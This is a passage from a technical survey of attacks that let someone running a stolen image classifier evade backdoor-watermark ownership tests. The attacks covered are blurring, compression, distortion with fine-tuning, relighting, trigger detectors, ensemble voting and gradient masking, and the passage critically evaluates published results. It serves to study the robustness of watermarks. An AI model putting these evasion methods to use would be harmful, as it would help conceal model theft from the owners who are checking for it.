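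A wide activation region is also easier to find deliberately. In trigger inversion, someone who has the model's weights uses gradients to reconstruct a pattern that acts like the hidden trigger. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the original, because any pattern inside the region will work. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified one-dimensional search that stays in the region once it enters. If the search starts inside the region with probability p, and each later step from outside enters it with probability q, its chance of success after n steps is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ. With p and q both at 1%, a search of 100 steps succeeds 64% of the time. A smaller region might halve both probabilities, which would reduce the success rate to 40%.

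Their experiments show the same tendency. For each of the ten backdoors, they trained ten clean and ten backdoored models and measured how well Neural Cleanse, a standard inversion method, could tell them apart. Differences in radius accounted for 60% of the variation in its performance (r² = 0.60). This relationship is fairly strong, but ten backdoors are a small sample and they differ in more than their radii.

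Finding a substitute trigger can be enough to remove the real one. Zhu and colleagues trained backdoored models a little further on a tenth of the training data, adding a reconstructed trigger to one picture in ten and keeping the correct labels. When Neural Cleanse was used to reconstruct the trigger, the original BadNet stamp afterwards worked on only 11.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Training that narrows the region of triggers that work can make a substitute much harder to find.

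But narrowing the region makes the trigger easier to disable, even by accident. An honest service may resize or compress every picture it receives. In the tests on the stamped patch, the mildest JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 71.4%, and the strongest reduced it to 39.2%. A trigger with a narrower region could fail completely under the same treatment, and the owner would see a low match rate even though the operator wasn't trying to evade the test.

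Le Merrer and colleagues' scheme deliberately uses triggers that lie close to the decision boundary, so their margins are small. Boenisch notes that the extra training moves the boundary only slightly. This leaves the model's other answers almost unchanged, but it also means that an operator may need to alter a trigger image only slightly to stop it working.

Most owners can reasonably aim for triggers that tolerate somewhat more alteration than ordinary pictures do, measured over the whole image. An operator who has to treat all pictures alike would then give customers wrong answers before the triggers stopped working. Making the triggers much more tolerant than this adds little protection against that operator and makes the watermark easier to find for anyone who has the model's weights.

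## Evasion by altering every incoming image

An operator who can't recognise trigger images can alter every incoming picture in the same way before the model classifies it. The evasion works if the model stops giving the triggers their preset labels but makes few new errors on customers' pictures. Lukas and colleagues class this kind of preprocessing among "removal attacks", as many papers do. This report counts it as evasion because altering only the pictures leaves the watermark in the model.

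### Noise, blur, compression and scaling

Random noise works poorly because most of its effects on the class scores cancel out. Blur, scaling and compression usually discard the finest detail, so they work best on triggers made of it.

*Checkerboard* (2026) gives an extreme case, a backdoor trigger that makes neighbouring pixels alternately a little brighter and a little darker. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it leaves a ninth of the pattern's strength, because five of the nine pixels are shifted one way and four the other. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 65% of the time after this filtering. Averaging over 5 by 5 blocks left a twenty-fifth of the strength and reduced the success rate to 11%. A coarser version of the trigger, made of 2 by 2 pixel squares, worked 44% of the time under the same 5 by 5 filter.

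In another of these tests, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cut the fine pattern's success rate to 0.67%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 93%. That accuracy is surprisingly high for a CIFAR-10 network not trained on blurred images, so the training data may have included some.

Scaling does similar damage. Halving a picture's width and height merges each 2 by 2 block of pixels into one value, and enlarging the picture again can't restore the lost detail. *Lite-BD* (2026) compared ten alterations on five kinds of CIFAR-10 backdoor, using 100 pictures, and found that halving and re-enlarging reduced the triggers' average success rate the most. Blurring and then resharpening came second.

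JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, and rounds the strength F of each pattern to a multiple of a step size Q:

stored strength = round(F / Q) × Q

With a step of 16, a strength of 100 becomes 96 and a strength of 7 becomes 0. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so faint patterns vanish first.

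In *ComMark*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this rounding as the trigger. Their model learns to give the preset label to any picture that has gone through a light, invisible JPEG-style compression. They tested alterations on a CIFAR-10 model that had not been trained on them. Cropping, rotation, scaling, noise, brightness changes and two kinds of rounding left at least 92% of the triggers working. Blur and JPEG2000 left 83% each, and WebP, another compression format, left 56%. WebP also caused 28% of ordinary pictures to receive the preset label, when only about 10% belong to that class, so an operator who relied on it would have given many customers wrong labels.

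Each trigger in *DeepTracer* combines four shrunken training pictures in one image. Across three datasets, the lowest match rates were 71% under blur and 64% under noise. Cropping pushed the rate below the 20% pass mark, but only at strengths that badly damaged ordinary accuracy.

### Distortion followed by fine-tuning

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, combined several alterations so that one method would work on every kind of trigger. The gateway enlarges a 32 by 32 picture to 160 by 160. It then picks random rows and columns, five pixels apart, and replaces each pixel in them with the median of its neighbourhood, which leaves a faint grid. Next it shifts or rotates the picture at random and applies an elastic distortion, which warps it. No pixel may move more than 15 places in either direction, which is three pixels at the original size, or nearly a tenth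 of the picture's width. Finally, it shrinks the picture back to 32 by 32.

The grid and the rounding from resizing affect faint perturbations, while the bending moves and deforms stamps. But distorted pictures are harder to classify correctly, so Guo and colleagues added a second stage. They distorted 25,000 unlabelled pictures, labelled them with the stolen model, and fine-tuned the model on the results for ten passes through the data.

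They tested 100 triggers of each kind, all of which worked before the attack. The fine-tuned results below are for pictures resembling the original training data:

| Dataset | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy, distortion only | Match rate, distortion only | Accuracy, with fine-tuning | Match rate, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Stamped patch | 93% | 85% | 9% | 91% | 1% |
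| CIFAR-10 | Stamped text | 94% | 84% | 11% | 91% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated image | 92% | 82% | 6% | 89% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Perturbed image | 92% | 82% | 43% | 89% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Stamped patch | 74% | 69% | 20% | 74% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Stamped text | 75% | 69% | 7% | 73% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated image | 73% | 68% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Perturbed image | 74% | 69% | 20% | 73% | 18% |

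The match rates are the lowest of five runs, while the accuracies are averages. This makes the attack look slightly better, but Guo and colleagues report that average match rates lead to the same conclusion.

Simple alterations and fine-tuning were each less effective alone. Guo and colleagues tried five existing methods, including compression, blurring and reducing the number of colour levels, and raised their strength until ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 70%. At that strength, 94% to 100% of the stamped patches still worked, but the match rate for unrelated images was 11% to 15%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Fine-tuning without distortion left CIFAR-10 match rates between 59% and 100%.

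This attack is serious because it defeats even a pass mark based on chance. With ten classes and 100 randomly labelled triggers, requiring 21 matches keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but only 4% of the unrelated-image triggers still worked after the attack. The operator lost about three points of accuracy. Fine-tuning on pictures from a different dataset lowered accuracy by about five points and left 8% of those triggers working.

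With distortion alone, stamped patches on CIFAR-100 kept a 20% match rate, above the 10% pass mark that Guo and colleagues had set. Stamps often share one preset label, so the binomial formula may not apply, but 20% would still be good evidence of copying because *DeepTracer* measured match rates of only about 1% for stamps on unmarked CIFAR-100 models. For perturbed images on CIFAR-10, match rates of 34% or 43% are weak evidence of copying, because both are below the 53% pass mark that Lukas and colleagues measured for that scheme.

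Fine-tuning changes the model, so the complete attack combines evasion with removal. Guo and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned model classifies undistorted triggers, so it isn't clear whether the watermark remained in the model.

### Relighting

Two years later, Wang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the model alone. They called it AdvNP, for "adversarial naturalness-aware perturbations", and it changes the apparent lighting in every picture. They set it out for faces, using a standard model of how light falls on a surface:

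I = R ⊙ f(N, L)

I is the picture, and R is the reflectance, meaning the colour each point would have under even light. N records which way the surface faces at each point, and L describes the lighting in nine numbers. The function f turns N and L into a brightness for each point, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Reflectance is hard to estimate from a photograph, but it cancels out if the attacker only wants to replace the old lighting L with new lighting L̃:

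Ĩ = [f(N, L̃) / f(N, L)] · I

If the new lighting reduces the brightness of a cheek from 0.8 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.5, so every pixel value there halves. A stamp on the cheek also darkens and loses half the contrast between its light and dark pixels.

The attacker chooses the new lighting separately for each picture:

L̃ = the L′ that maximises D(φ([f(N, L′) / f(N, L)] · I), φ(I)), subject to ‖L′ − L‖∞ ≤ ε

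Here φ is a function, normally a neural network, that turns a face into a list of features, and D measures the distance between two such lists. Under the constraint, none of the nine lighting numbers may change by more than ε. The attacker looks for the permitted lighting that makes the face's features as different as possible from the original's. A second network then renders the picture with realistic shadows.

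This formula contains no trigger or preset label, so the attacker can apply it to any picture without knowing whether it is a trigger. It also omits the correct label, so only the limit ε protects ordinary accuracy. The rest of the formula pushes a face away from the features that a recognition system probably relies on. The attack works only if triggers are more fragile than faces, as Wang and colleagues conjectured they are.

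The attacker doesn't know which watermarking method the owner used, has none of the original training data and never changes the model's weights. This attacker is weaker than an adaptive one. In one variant, a separate network checks each picture for a visible patch so that the gateway can relight that area more strongly.

### Results by trigger type

Wang and colleagues tested two large datasets, ImageNet and the celebrity photographs of CelebA, with several network designs. These are the results for the VGG16 network, trained on 64 ordinary pictures for every trigger:

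| Dataset | Trigger | Ordinary accuracy | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Unrelated image | 60% → 50% | 94% → 5% |
| ImageNet | Stamped text | 64% → 55% | 92% → 68% |
| ImageNet | Stamped text, patch located | 64% → 45% | 92% → 60% |
| ImageNet | Perturbed image | 62% → 50% | 94% → 60% |
| CelebA | Unrelated image | 84% → 75% | 95% → 10% |
| CelebA | Stamped text | 85% → 72% | 93% → 50% |
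| CelebA | Stamped text, patch located | 85% → 62% | 94% → 33% |
| CelebA | Perturbed image | 86% → 73% | 92% → 60% |
| Separate photo set | Semantic (emoji sticker) | 90% → 85% | 92% → 87% |
| Separate photo set | Semantic, with scaling added | 90% → 50% | 92% → 26% |

The sticker triggers failed only when Wang and colleagues added scaling, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 40 points. They suggest that fine-tuning could restore the accuracy, as it did for Guo and colleagues, but they didn't test this.

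The reported average success rate of 60.9% is of little use to a tester because it combines results across trigger types, while an owner usually has only one type and needs to know how that type performs. It also measures the fall in match rate relative to its starting value, so a drop from 92% to 68% counts as 26% success even though 32% of the triggers then fail.

Wang and colleagues compared relighting with Guo and colleagues' distortions and reported that relighting did better in most settings. On ImageNet, the distortions reduced VGG16's accuracy from 64% to 14% and still left 44% of the stamps working. On CelebA, accuracy fell to 40% and 77% of the stamps survived. These results are so much worse than those on CIFAR-10 that Wang and colleagues probably left out the fine-tuning stage of Guo and colleagues' attack. If so, they compared relighting with only half of that attack. The results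 still show that settings developed on tiny images may transfer badly to larger ones.

Independent evidence on relighting is scarce. Later work has mostly tested simpler alterations, and the closest test by Yang and colleagues was a change of brightness. On CIFAR-10, 93% of their triggers still worked after this change, even without rehearsal in training. But a uniform change in brightness is much milder than a computed pattern of light and shadow, and the triggers were of a different kind.

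### Does the service still work?

On CelebA with VGG16 and stamped triggers, AdvNP lowered accuracy from 85% to 72%, which nearly doubled the error rate. Few people would pay the same price for a face-recognition service with that many more errors, which casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' claim that AdvNP preserves the model's usefulness.

Ordinary accuracy fell by at least eight points in every test with unrelated, stamped or perturbed triggers, on both datasets and all the networks. These results would all fail Lee and colleagues' five-point limit. Only the tests with stickers stayed within it, and in those the watermark survived. It would be fair to say that accuracy was better preserved than under the rival attack.

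The denoising test has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues considered an owner who expects altered pictures and builds a denoising step into the model. They used a kernel prediction network, which re-estimates each pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights computed separately for each location. If denoising undid the relighting, the stamps would work again.

Instead, the match rate fell further. For one VGG16 model on CelebA, it fell from 93% to 50% with relighting, and to 13% with relighting and denoising. In the other three tests it ended between 21% and 31%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack survives denoising, though they acknowledge that ordinary accuracy suffers. But accuracy ended between 4% and 8% in all four tests, so the service no longer worked, and accuracy had fallen proportionately more than the match rate.

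The experiment also lacks a comparison with denoising alone, so it can't show whether the denoiser or the combination destroyed the pictures. It shows that this denoiser is a bad defence, but gives almost no evidence of how well relighting would work against a denoiser that left normal pictures recognisable.

### What chance would produce

A fall from 94% to 5% may not remove the watermark, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and random guessing would match only about 0.1% of the trigger labels. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of triggers, but they say they kept the original papers' settings. For unrelated images, those would be Adi and colleagues' 100 pictures with random labels, so 5% would be about five matches.

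On those assumptions, an independent model would match 0.1 triggers on average. By the binomial formula, it would match at least three about once in 6,650 tests and at least five about once in 14 million. The operator's preprocessing doesn't change these odds, because the randomness is in the labels.

Across four networks and two training mixes, between 3% and 10% of the unrelated triggers survived relighting on ImageNet. Seven of the eight results were 5% or higher and would pass a threshold set for one false alarm in a million. The eighth result, 3%, would pass a threshold set for one in a thousand. AdvNP's most successful attack on ImageNet therefore leaves the owner with a strong case, provided the owner committed to the labels in advance and didn't demand a high match rate.

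If Wang and colleagues had used only 20 triggers, though, a 5% match rate would be a single match, which an independent model would achieve in about 2% of tests.

The CelebA results are harder to judge because the paper doesn't state how many people the model distinguished. If it distinguished ten, at least ten matches on 100 randomly labelled triggers would occur by chance in more than half of all tests. If it distinguished 100, this would happen about once in 13 million tests.

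The formula doesn't cover stamps that share one label. Even so, 55% to 68% of stamps survived ordinary relighting on ImageNet, and an unmarked model seems unlikely to reach that rate because the few measured baselines for stamps are much lower. For perturbed images, the preset label is the correct one, and relighting also lowers the rate at which unmarked models match it. The tester would therefore have to run unmarked models on similarly altered pictures.

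AdvNP would defeat nearly every watermark in these experiments if the pass mark were 90%. With a pass mark based on chance and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, none of the ImageNet results for unrelated images defeats the test. Guo and colleagues' attack is more worrying by the chance-based measure, because it left no matches for unrelated images on CIFAR-100.

### The trade-off and a way round it

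Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied in *REFINE* why altering every image lowers accuracy. They were defending a model against someone else's backdoor, but the operator of a stolen model is in the same position, since both must disable an unknown trigger and still serve customers. They tried two alterations on a CIFAR-10 model with a stamped backdoor. One shrinks each picture and pads the edges, and the other hides parts of the picture and has a network fill them in. Stronger settings of either one made the trigger fail more often but lowered accuracy on ordinary images, because a defender who doesn't know which features belong to the trigger has to disturb all of them.

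They support this with a theorem about a classifier F with K classes:

average of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖₂ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

The left side is the average change in the class probabilities when picture x becomes x̃. W₁ measures how far the alteration moves the pictures' internal features as a group, and α depends on how closely each altered picture is tied to its original. If an alteration barely moves the triggers' features, the theorem limits how much the alteration can change the model's outputs for the triggers.

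The theorem's limit is almost meaningless for a fixed alteration such as a blur, because each picture determines its altered version exactly, which makes α enormous. The theorem also doesn't show that moving the triggers' features must move those of ordinary pictures. A blur that left accuracy at 93% removed the fine checkerboard, whereas stamped patches on CIFAR-10 survived blurring that cut accuracy to 66%. The trade-off depends on how much the trigger and the ordinary pictures rely on the same detail, which also explains why no single radius predicts the outcome.

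Chen and colleagues' own method avoids part of the trade-off by changing the answers as well as the pictures. They assign a new meaning to each of the model's labels. For example, the gateway reports "frog" whenever the model returns "truck". They then train a network in front of the model to alter pictures of frogs so that the model classifies them as trucks. In the notation R(M(A(x))), A and R change together while the model M stays the same.

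The pictures no longer have to keep their original features, so the first network can alter them drastically while customers still get correct answers. It is trained on ordinary pictures without triggers, so it doesn't learn to preserve a trigger's preset label. An operator could use the method against an ownership test with only unlabelled pictures similar to the original training data. However, Chen and colleagues designed it for stamped and invisible backdoors, and it may not work against a hundred unrelated images with random labels.

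Generative models can also be used to rebuild each image. To deal with faint backdoor triggers, *BDFirewall* (2025) adds a little random noise in 20 small steps, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to recover pictures from noise, to produce a clean version. The noise breaks up the trigger, and the rebuilding restores much of what customers need. But running a diffusion model on every query takes a lot of computation, and faint triggers are the easiest target. For visible patches, *BDFirewall* relies on earlier stages, and *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) alters only the regions that seem to be driving the model's answer rather than the whole image.

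## Evasion by singling out trigger images

Altering every image disrupts the triggers but also makes the stolen model misclassify some customers' images. An operator can avoid most of this damage by using a detector at the gateway to score how much each image looks like a trigger. The gateway interferes only with images that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the model unchanged.

### What the detector has to achieve

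Suppose the detector flags a share d of the triggers and a share f of ordinary pictures, and the gateway answers every flagged query with a random one of the C classes. If the stolen copy would otherwise match every trigger, and its ordinary accuracy is a, the averages become:

match rate = (1 − d) + d / C

ordinary accuracy = a(1 − f) + f / C

In a test with ten classes and 100 triggers, suppose the copy uses a detector that catches 95% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, and that it answers flagged images at random. Five triggers get through and match, and random answers match about 9.5 of the other 95. The owner sees about 14.5 matches, while an independent model would average 10 and would reach 15 or more in about 7% of tests. With a pass mark of 21 matches, the test would detect the copy only about one time in 20. The copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures falls from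 94% to about 93.2%, which few customers would notice.

The result is very different when triggers resemble normal images:

| Triggers caught | Normal images flagged | Matches out of 100 | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 14.5 | 93.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 55 | 93.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.1 | 93.2% |
| 88% | 88% | 20.8 | 20% |

In the last two rows, the detector can't distinguish trigger images from ordinary ones, so any threshold flags both at the same rate. The operator can then get below the pass mark only by flagging so many ordinary images that the service becomes useless.

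The number of classes also matters, because random answers rarely match when there are many classes. With 100 classes, the 95% detector leaves about six matches, and an independent model would get six or more only about once in 1,900 tests.

### A detector for abstract images

Hitaj and Mancini built their detector from the stolen model. They removed the model's output layer, so that it turned each picture into a list of features instead of class scores. They then trained a small three-layer network to use these features to tell clean pictures from possible triggers. Half the training pictures were photographs and half were abstract images, some generated by a program and some collected online. They also added digitally altered photographs so that the detector might recognise other kinds of trigger. Training took 50 passes through the data, each lasting less than two seconds on a laptop.

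Their gateway returns a random class for flagged queries, because refusing them might make the owner suspicious. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) uses the same design to test watermarks on text-embedding services.

Hitaj and Mancini built detectors from five ImageNet networks, with accuracies between 93.0% and 95.8%. They conclude that fewer than 10% of triggers would get through, too few to raise an alarm. But accuracy combines two kinds of error. On a test set with equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures, 93% accuracy could mean that the detector misses 7% of triggers and wrongly flags 7% of ordinary pictures, or that it misses 14% of triggers and flags no ordinary pictures. In the first case, a classifier with 75% accuracy would fall to just under 70%, a noticeable loss.

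Matches on even 7% of triggers may be enough to support an ownership claim. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an independent model would match seven or more of 100 randomly labelled triggers about once in 68 billion tests. This is only a calculation, because Hitaj and Mancini report no match rates for a watermarked model behind the detector, but it suggests that their detector would fail to prevent verification if the pass mark were based on chance.

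A detector trained on abstract images may also miss other kinds of triggers. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that this attack can't defeat stamps, noise or triggers drawn from normal data unless the operator knows more about the watermark. The objection is reasonable if the operator is guessing, but an adaptive attacker can make practice triggers to train the detector on.

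### Rebuilding suspicious pictures

Namba and Sakuma, in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, detect triggers without needing any examples of them. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary pictures, it reproduces them fairly well but tends to weaken stamps and noise. Their gateway flags a picture x if either of two scores is too high:

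reconstruction loss = ‖x − AE(x)‖²

change in the answer = JSD(M(x), M(AE(x)))

AE(x) is the rebuilt picture, and M gives the stolen model's probability for each class. The reconstruction loss is high when a picture contains something the autoencoder can't reproduce. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is high when the model's prediction changes, for example from "airplane" back to "ship" when rebuilding removes a stamp.

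The operator sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for their own ordinary pictures. Each check therefore wrongly flags about 5% of such pictures, and the two together flag between 5% and 10%. Answering flagged pictures at random would reduce the accuracy of a ten-class model with 91% accuracy by about four to eight points. Namba and Sakuma's gateway instead classifies the rebuilt picture, so a customer can still get the right answer for a flagged picture. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two to three points on CIFAR-10 and two to five on CIFAR-100.

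They tested nine kinds of trigger on four datasets. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: flagged | CIFAR-10: match rate after rebuilding | Traffic signs: flagged | Traffic signs: match rate after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey "TEST" stamp | 98% | 7% | 14% | 39% |
| Blue "TEST" stamp | 100% | 2% | 95% | 20% |
| Red heart stamp | 98% | 39% | 10% | 28% |
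| Photograph with noise | 100% | 1% | 51% | 5% |
| Handwritten "1" | 27% | 100% | 12% | 78% |
| Perturbed image | 100% | 73% | 3% | 90% |
| Pure random noise | 100% | 23% | 100% | 10% |

Namba and Sakuma measured match rates after rebuilding every trigger, whether or not the detector had flagged it. The full attack rebuilds only flagged images, so a trigger stops matching only if the detector flags it and rebuilding then changes the classifier's output. Rebuilding every red-heart trigger on traffic signs would leave only 28% matching, but the detector flagged just 10% of them, so at least 90% would still match in the full attack. The attack is much more effective against stamps on CIFAR-10, where detection and rebuilding both usually succeed.

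The handwritten "1" survives on CIFAR-10 because the autoencoder's reconstruction never changed its label. An autoencoder can probably reproduce a plain stroke on a plain background easily, even if it was trained only on photographs. The 73% for perturbed images is weaker evidence of ownership than it seems, because unmarked models often match these triggers too.

### Detection rates for eleven schemes

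Lee and colleagues ran six existing attacks on 55 watermarked models, one for each combination of eleven watermarking schemes and five datasets. Three of the attacks try to remove the watermark: fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the model's weights) and training a new model on the stolen model's answers. Two support a rival claim of ownership. The sixth is evasion, which only three of the eleven original papers had tested.

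For evasion, they trained a separate autoencoder for each class, using half of the test set. When a query arrives, the stolen model classifies it, and the autoencoder for that class tries to reproduce it. The gateway flags the picture if any of three measures of the difference is too high. Lee and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are its accuracies for six of the schemes:

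| Trigger | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped content | 98% | 98% | 99% | 80% | 89% |
| Photograph with noise | 98% | 98% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Unrelated image | 98% | 98% | 50% | 39% | 87% |
| Abstract image | 100% | 87% | 68% | 60% | 81% |
| Perturbed image | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Relabelled normal image | 63% | 86% | 78% | 56% | 82% |

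Across all eleven schemes, the detector reached at least 85% accuracy on 38 of the 55 models, and Lee and colleagues count these as successful evasions. But 85% can be too low to evade the watermark test. A detector with that accuracy that makes no mistakes on ordinary pictures catches only 70% of the triggers. If the caught triggers get random answers from ten classes, about 37 out of 100 triggers would still match, well above a pass mark of 21. Getting below 21 would take about 94% accuracy, which the detector reached for ten of the eleven schemes on MNIST but only four on CIFAR-10.

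The detector also flagged too many ordinary pictures on TinyImageNet. Its 39% accuracy is below 50%, which means that it flagged more ordinary pictures than triggers, and the size of the gap means that it flagged at least 21% of the ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues had chosen thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of ordinary pictures, but they checked this on the pictures used to train the autoencoders. With 200 classes, some autoencoders were trained on only about 25 pictures. An operator who wrongly flagged a fifth of all queries and answered them at random would soon lose customers.

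Namba and Sakuma designed the relabelled normal images to escape detection. The owner teaches the model wrong labels for some ordinary training pictures, such as "cat" for one particular picture of a dog. Lee and colleagues call this the only one of the eleven schemes robust against evasion, because its triggers come from the same distribution as the training data. The detector did fall short of 85% on four of the five datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it was better at spotting relabelled pictures than abstract ones.

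The operator of a stolen model sees its answers and can check whether they fit the pictures. If the model classifies a dog as a cat, Lee and colleagues' gateway passes the picture to the cat autoencoder, which probably reproduces it badly. This could expose ordinary-looking triggers, which Namba and Sakuma argue are indistinguishable from normal pictures because the operator never sees the owner's labels.

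Fine-tuning can also defeat a watermark whose trigger images escape detection. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models that had learned relabelled images, the match rate fell to 6% or less on all five datasets.

### When the operator knows the scheme

Lee and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers. Such an attacker trains an autoencoder to turn suitable source pictures into imitation triggers. Against the abstract-image scheme, for example, the sources can be abstract images from the internet. For a source picture x, an imitation x′ and a chosen label y, the training loss is:

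L = L_ae(x, x′) + λ · L_f(y, M(x′))

The first term keeps the imitation close to the style of the real triggers, and the second makes the stolen model label it y. The factor λ balances the two. The attacker doesn't know the preset labels, so they repeat the process for every class. Each class took 3 to 12 minutes.

Lee and colleagues used the imitations to remove the watermark rather than evade the test. They fine-tuned the stolen model to give the imitation triggers random other labels, hoping that it would unlearn the real ones too. On CIFAR-10, 99% of the noise triggers still worked after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4% after this adaptive version. For unrelated images, the match rate fell from 99% to 17%. But knowing the scheme didn't help with stamps on traffic signs, where ordinary fine-tuning left a match rate of 0.4% and the adaptive version left 54%, apparently because the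 autoencoder imitated stamps poorly.

An adaptive attacker can also train a filter to separate triggers from normal queries. In the method that Li, Wang and Zhu study in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, a 2023 conference paper, the attacker makes Q triggers with the scheme's own trigger generator and collects Q normal queries from customers as training data. This is realistic for schemes that generate triggers from a secret key, because the generator has to be public so that a judge can reconstruct the triggers.

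When the filter flags a query, the gateway returns a class other than the one the model chose. This works better than returning a random class, which sometimes matches by chance. In the ten-class example, this method would leave five matches instead of 14.5. An independent model scores five or fewer in about 6% of tests, so a score that low wouldn't be clear evidence of interference.

Li and colleagues measure a scheme's security against this attack with the capsulation attack score:

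CAS = 2 × (1 − the highest AUC of any filter)

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the filter gives a random trigger a higher suspicion score than a random normal query. A filter that always ranks triggers higher has an AUC of 1, so the scheme scores 0. If no filter does better than guessing, the highest AUC is 0.5 and the scheme scores 1. An AUC of 0.95 gives a score of 0.1.

Nobody can try every possible filter, so a measured score is an upper limit on the true one. Li and colleagues tried four simple types, from nearest-neighbour comparison to a small neural network, on three datasets. Scores fell when they used more complex filters or more practice triggers. As a countermeasure, they propose taking triggers from the training data, and these scored higher than noise, stamps, faint perturbations and pictures with impossible pixel values.

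The score is useful for comparing schemes, but it doesn't give the match rate an owner should expect. AUC averages over all thresholds, and an operator can use only those that flag few customers. Suppose one filter catches 80% of triggers with no false flags and can't separate the rest from normal queries. Another catches no triggers until it has flagged 10% of normal queries, and then catches them all. Both have an AUC of 0.9 and a score of 0.2. If there are ten classes and flagged queries get random answers, the first filter leaves 28 matches out of 100 and doesn't reduce accuracy. The second leaves only the ten matches expected by chance, but reduces ordinary accuracy from 94% to about 86%.

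The filters that Li and colleagues describe also examine only the image. A high score therefore doesn't rule out detection by a method like Lee and colleagues', which compares the image with the model's output.

### Triggers made from normal pictures

An owner can make a new trigger out of normal pictures instead of relabelling an existing picture. *DeepTracer*, whose triggers each combine four shrunken photographs, tests them against two general-purpose methods for finding unusual data. Local outlier factor flags items in sparser surroundings than their neighbours, and isolation forest flags items that a few random splits can separate from the rest. On the original watermarked models, the two methods flagged at most 37% of the triggers and less than 1% of normal images, and the match rate stayed above 66%.

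These results show that the triggers can escape a detector that wasn't designed to find them. An adaptive attacker could train a filter on thousands of four-photograph collages, and it would probably recognize the triggers by the seams across the middle of each picture. The paper tests attackers who know about the collages, but those attackers use collages to fine-tune the model, not to filter queries.

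Better features may be enough to find triggers, even without practice triggers. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) also used isolation forests, but with features from CLIP, a large general-purpose image model. For a scheme that makes triggers by mixing pictures from two classes, this filter left 1% of the triggers working on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), 34% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100. Making triggers from normal pictures therefore doesn't guarantee that they look normal.

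The researchers' own triggers withstood the filter much better. A generative model produces realistic pictures that ordinary classifiers get wrong, and the owner trains the marked model to label them correctly. After filtering, these triggers scored between 92% and 94% on the three datasets, even after the researchers subtracted the score on a control set. The filter also reduced ordinary accuracy by three to eight points across the schemes they tested, which hurt the operator even when the filter worked.

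### Voting without a detector

Hitaj and Mancini's other attack uses several stolen models for the same task and doesn't require the operator to recognise triggers. The gateway sends each query to all the models and returns the most common answer, or one at random if no answer wins. The models usually agree on customers' pictures, but only one of them has learned any particular owner's triggers.

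The test used seven models trained on MNIST, all with accuracy above 99% on ordinary images. Each had its own watermark of ten abstract images with random labels. When the seven models voted, an average of about 25.5% of each owner's triggers still received their assigned labels. That rate is weak evidence of ownership with ten triggers but would be strong evidence with 100. With three models voting, the average was 34%.

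Some triggers can survive the majority vote by chance. Suppose that, with ten classes, the watermarked model returns the preset label and the other two models answer at random. At least one of those two matches the preset label 19% of the time, giving that label a majority. All three models give different labels 72% of the time, and the random choice then picks the preset label in a third of those cases. The expected match rate is 19% + 24% = 43%. The measured rate was lower, but with only 30 triggers, the difference could be due to chance.

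Hitaj and Mancini put the match rate for seven ImageNet models at around 15%, close to the one in seven expected when all the models disagree. With 100 triggers, that would give about 15 matches, too few to reach a high pass mark but enough to reach one based on chance.

Voting shouldn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and may improve it, but the operator has to steal several good models and run all of them for every query. Voting may also work best against the triggers that are hardest to detect. Independent models often disagree about a strange abstract image, so the preset label has a chance of being chosen at random. If the trigger is an ordinary picture of a dog that one model was trained to label "cat", nearly all the others will label it "dog" and outvote that model. Hitaj and Mancini didn't test such triggers, but an owner who relabels normal pictures to get past a detector probably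 makes the triggers easier to outvote.

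## What gradient masking hides and what it cannot hide

The evasion methods above change the stolen model's inputs or outputs. Gradient masking instead makes the model's gradients useless for search without a corresponding shift in its decision boundaries. An ordinary trigger test doesn't use gradients, so masking matters mainly to an operator searching a stolen model for its trigger, an owner whose test extracts a signature from the gradients, and anyone who uses gradients to measure how much alteration a trigger survives.

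### How gradients become useless

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used "gradient masking" for defences against adversarial perturbations that leave the attacker without a useful gradient. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar picture in its training data. A tiny change to a picture rarely changes which neighbour is nearest, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The boundaries between labels still exist, and may be just as close to the picture as they would be without masking.

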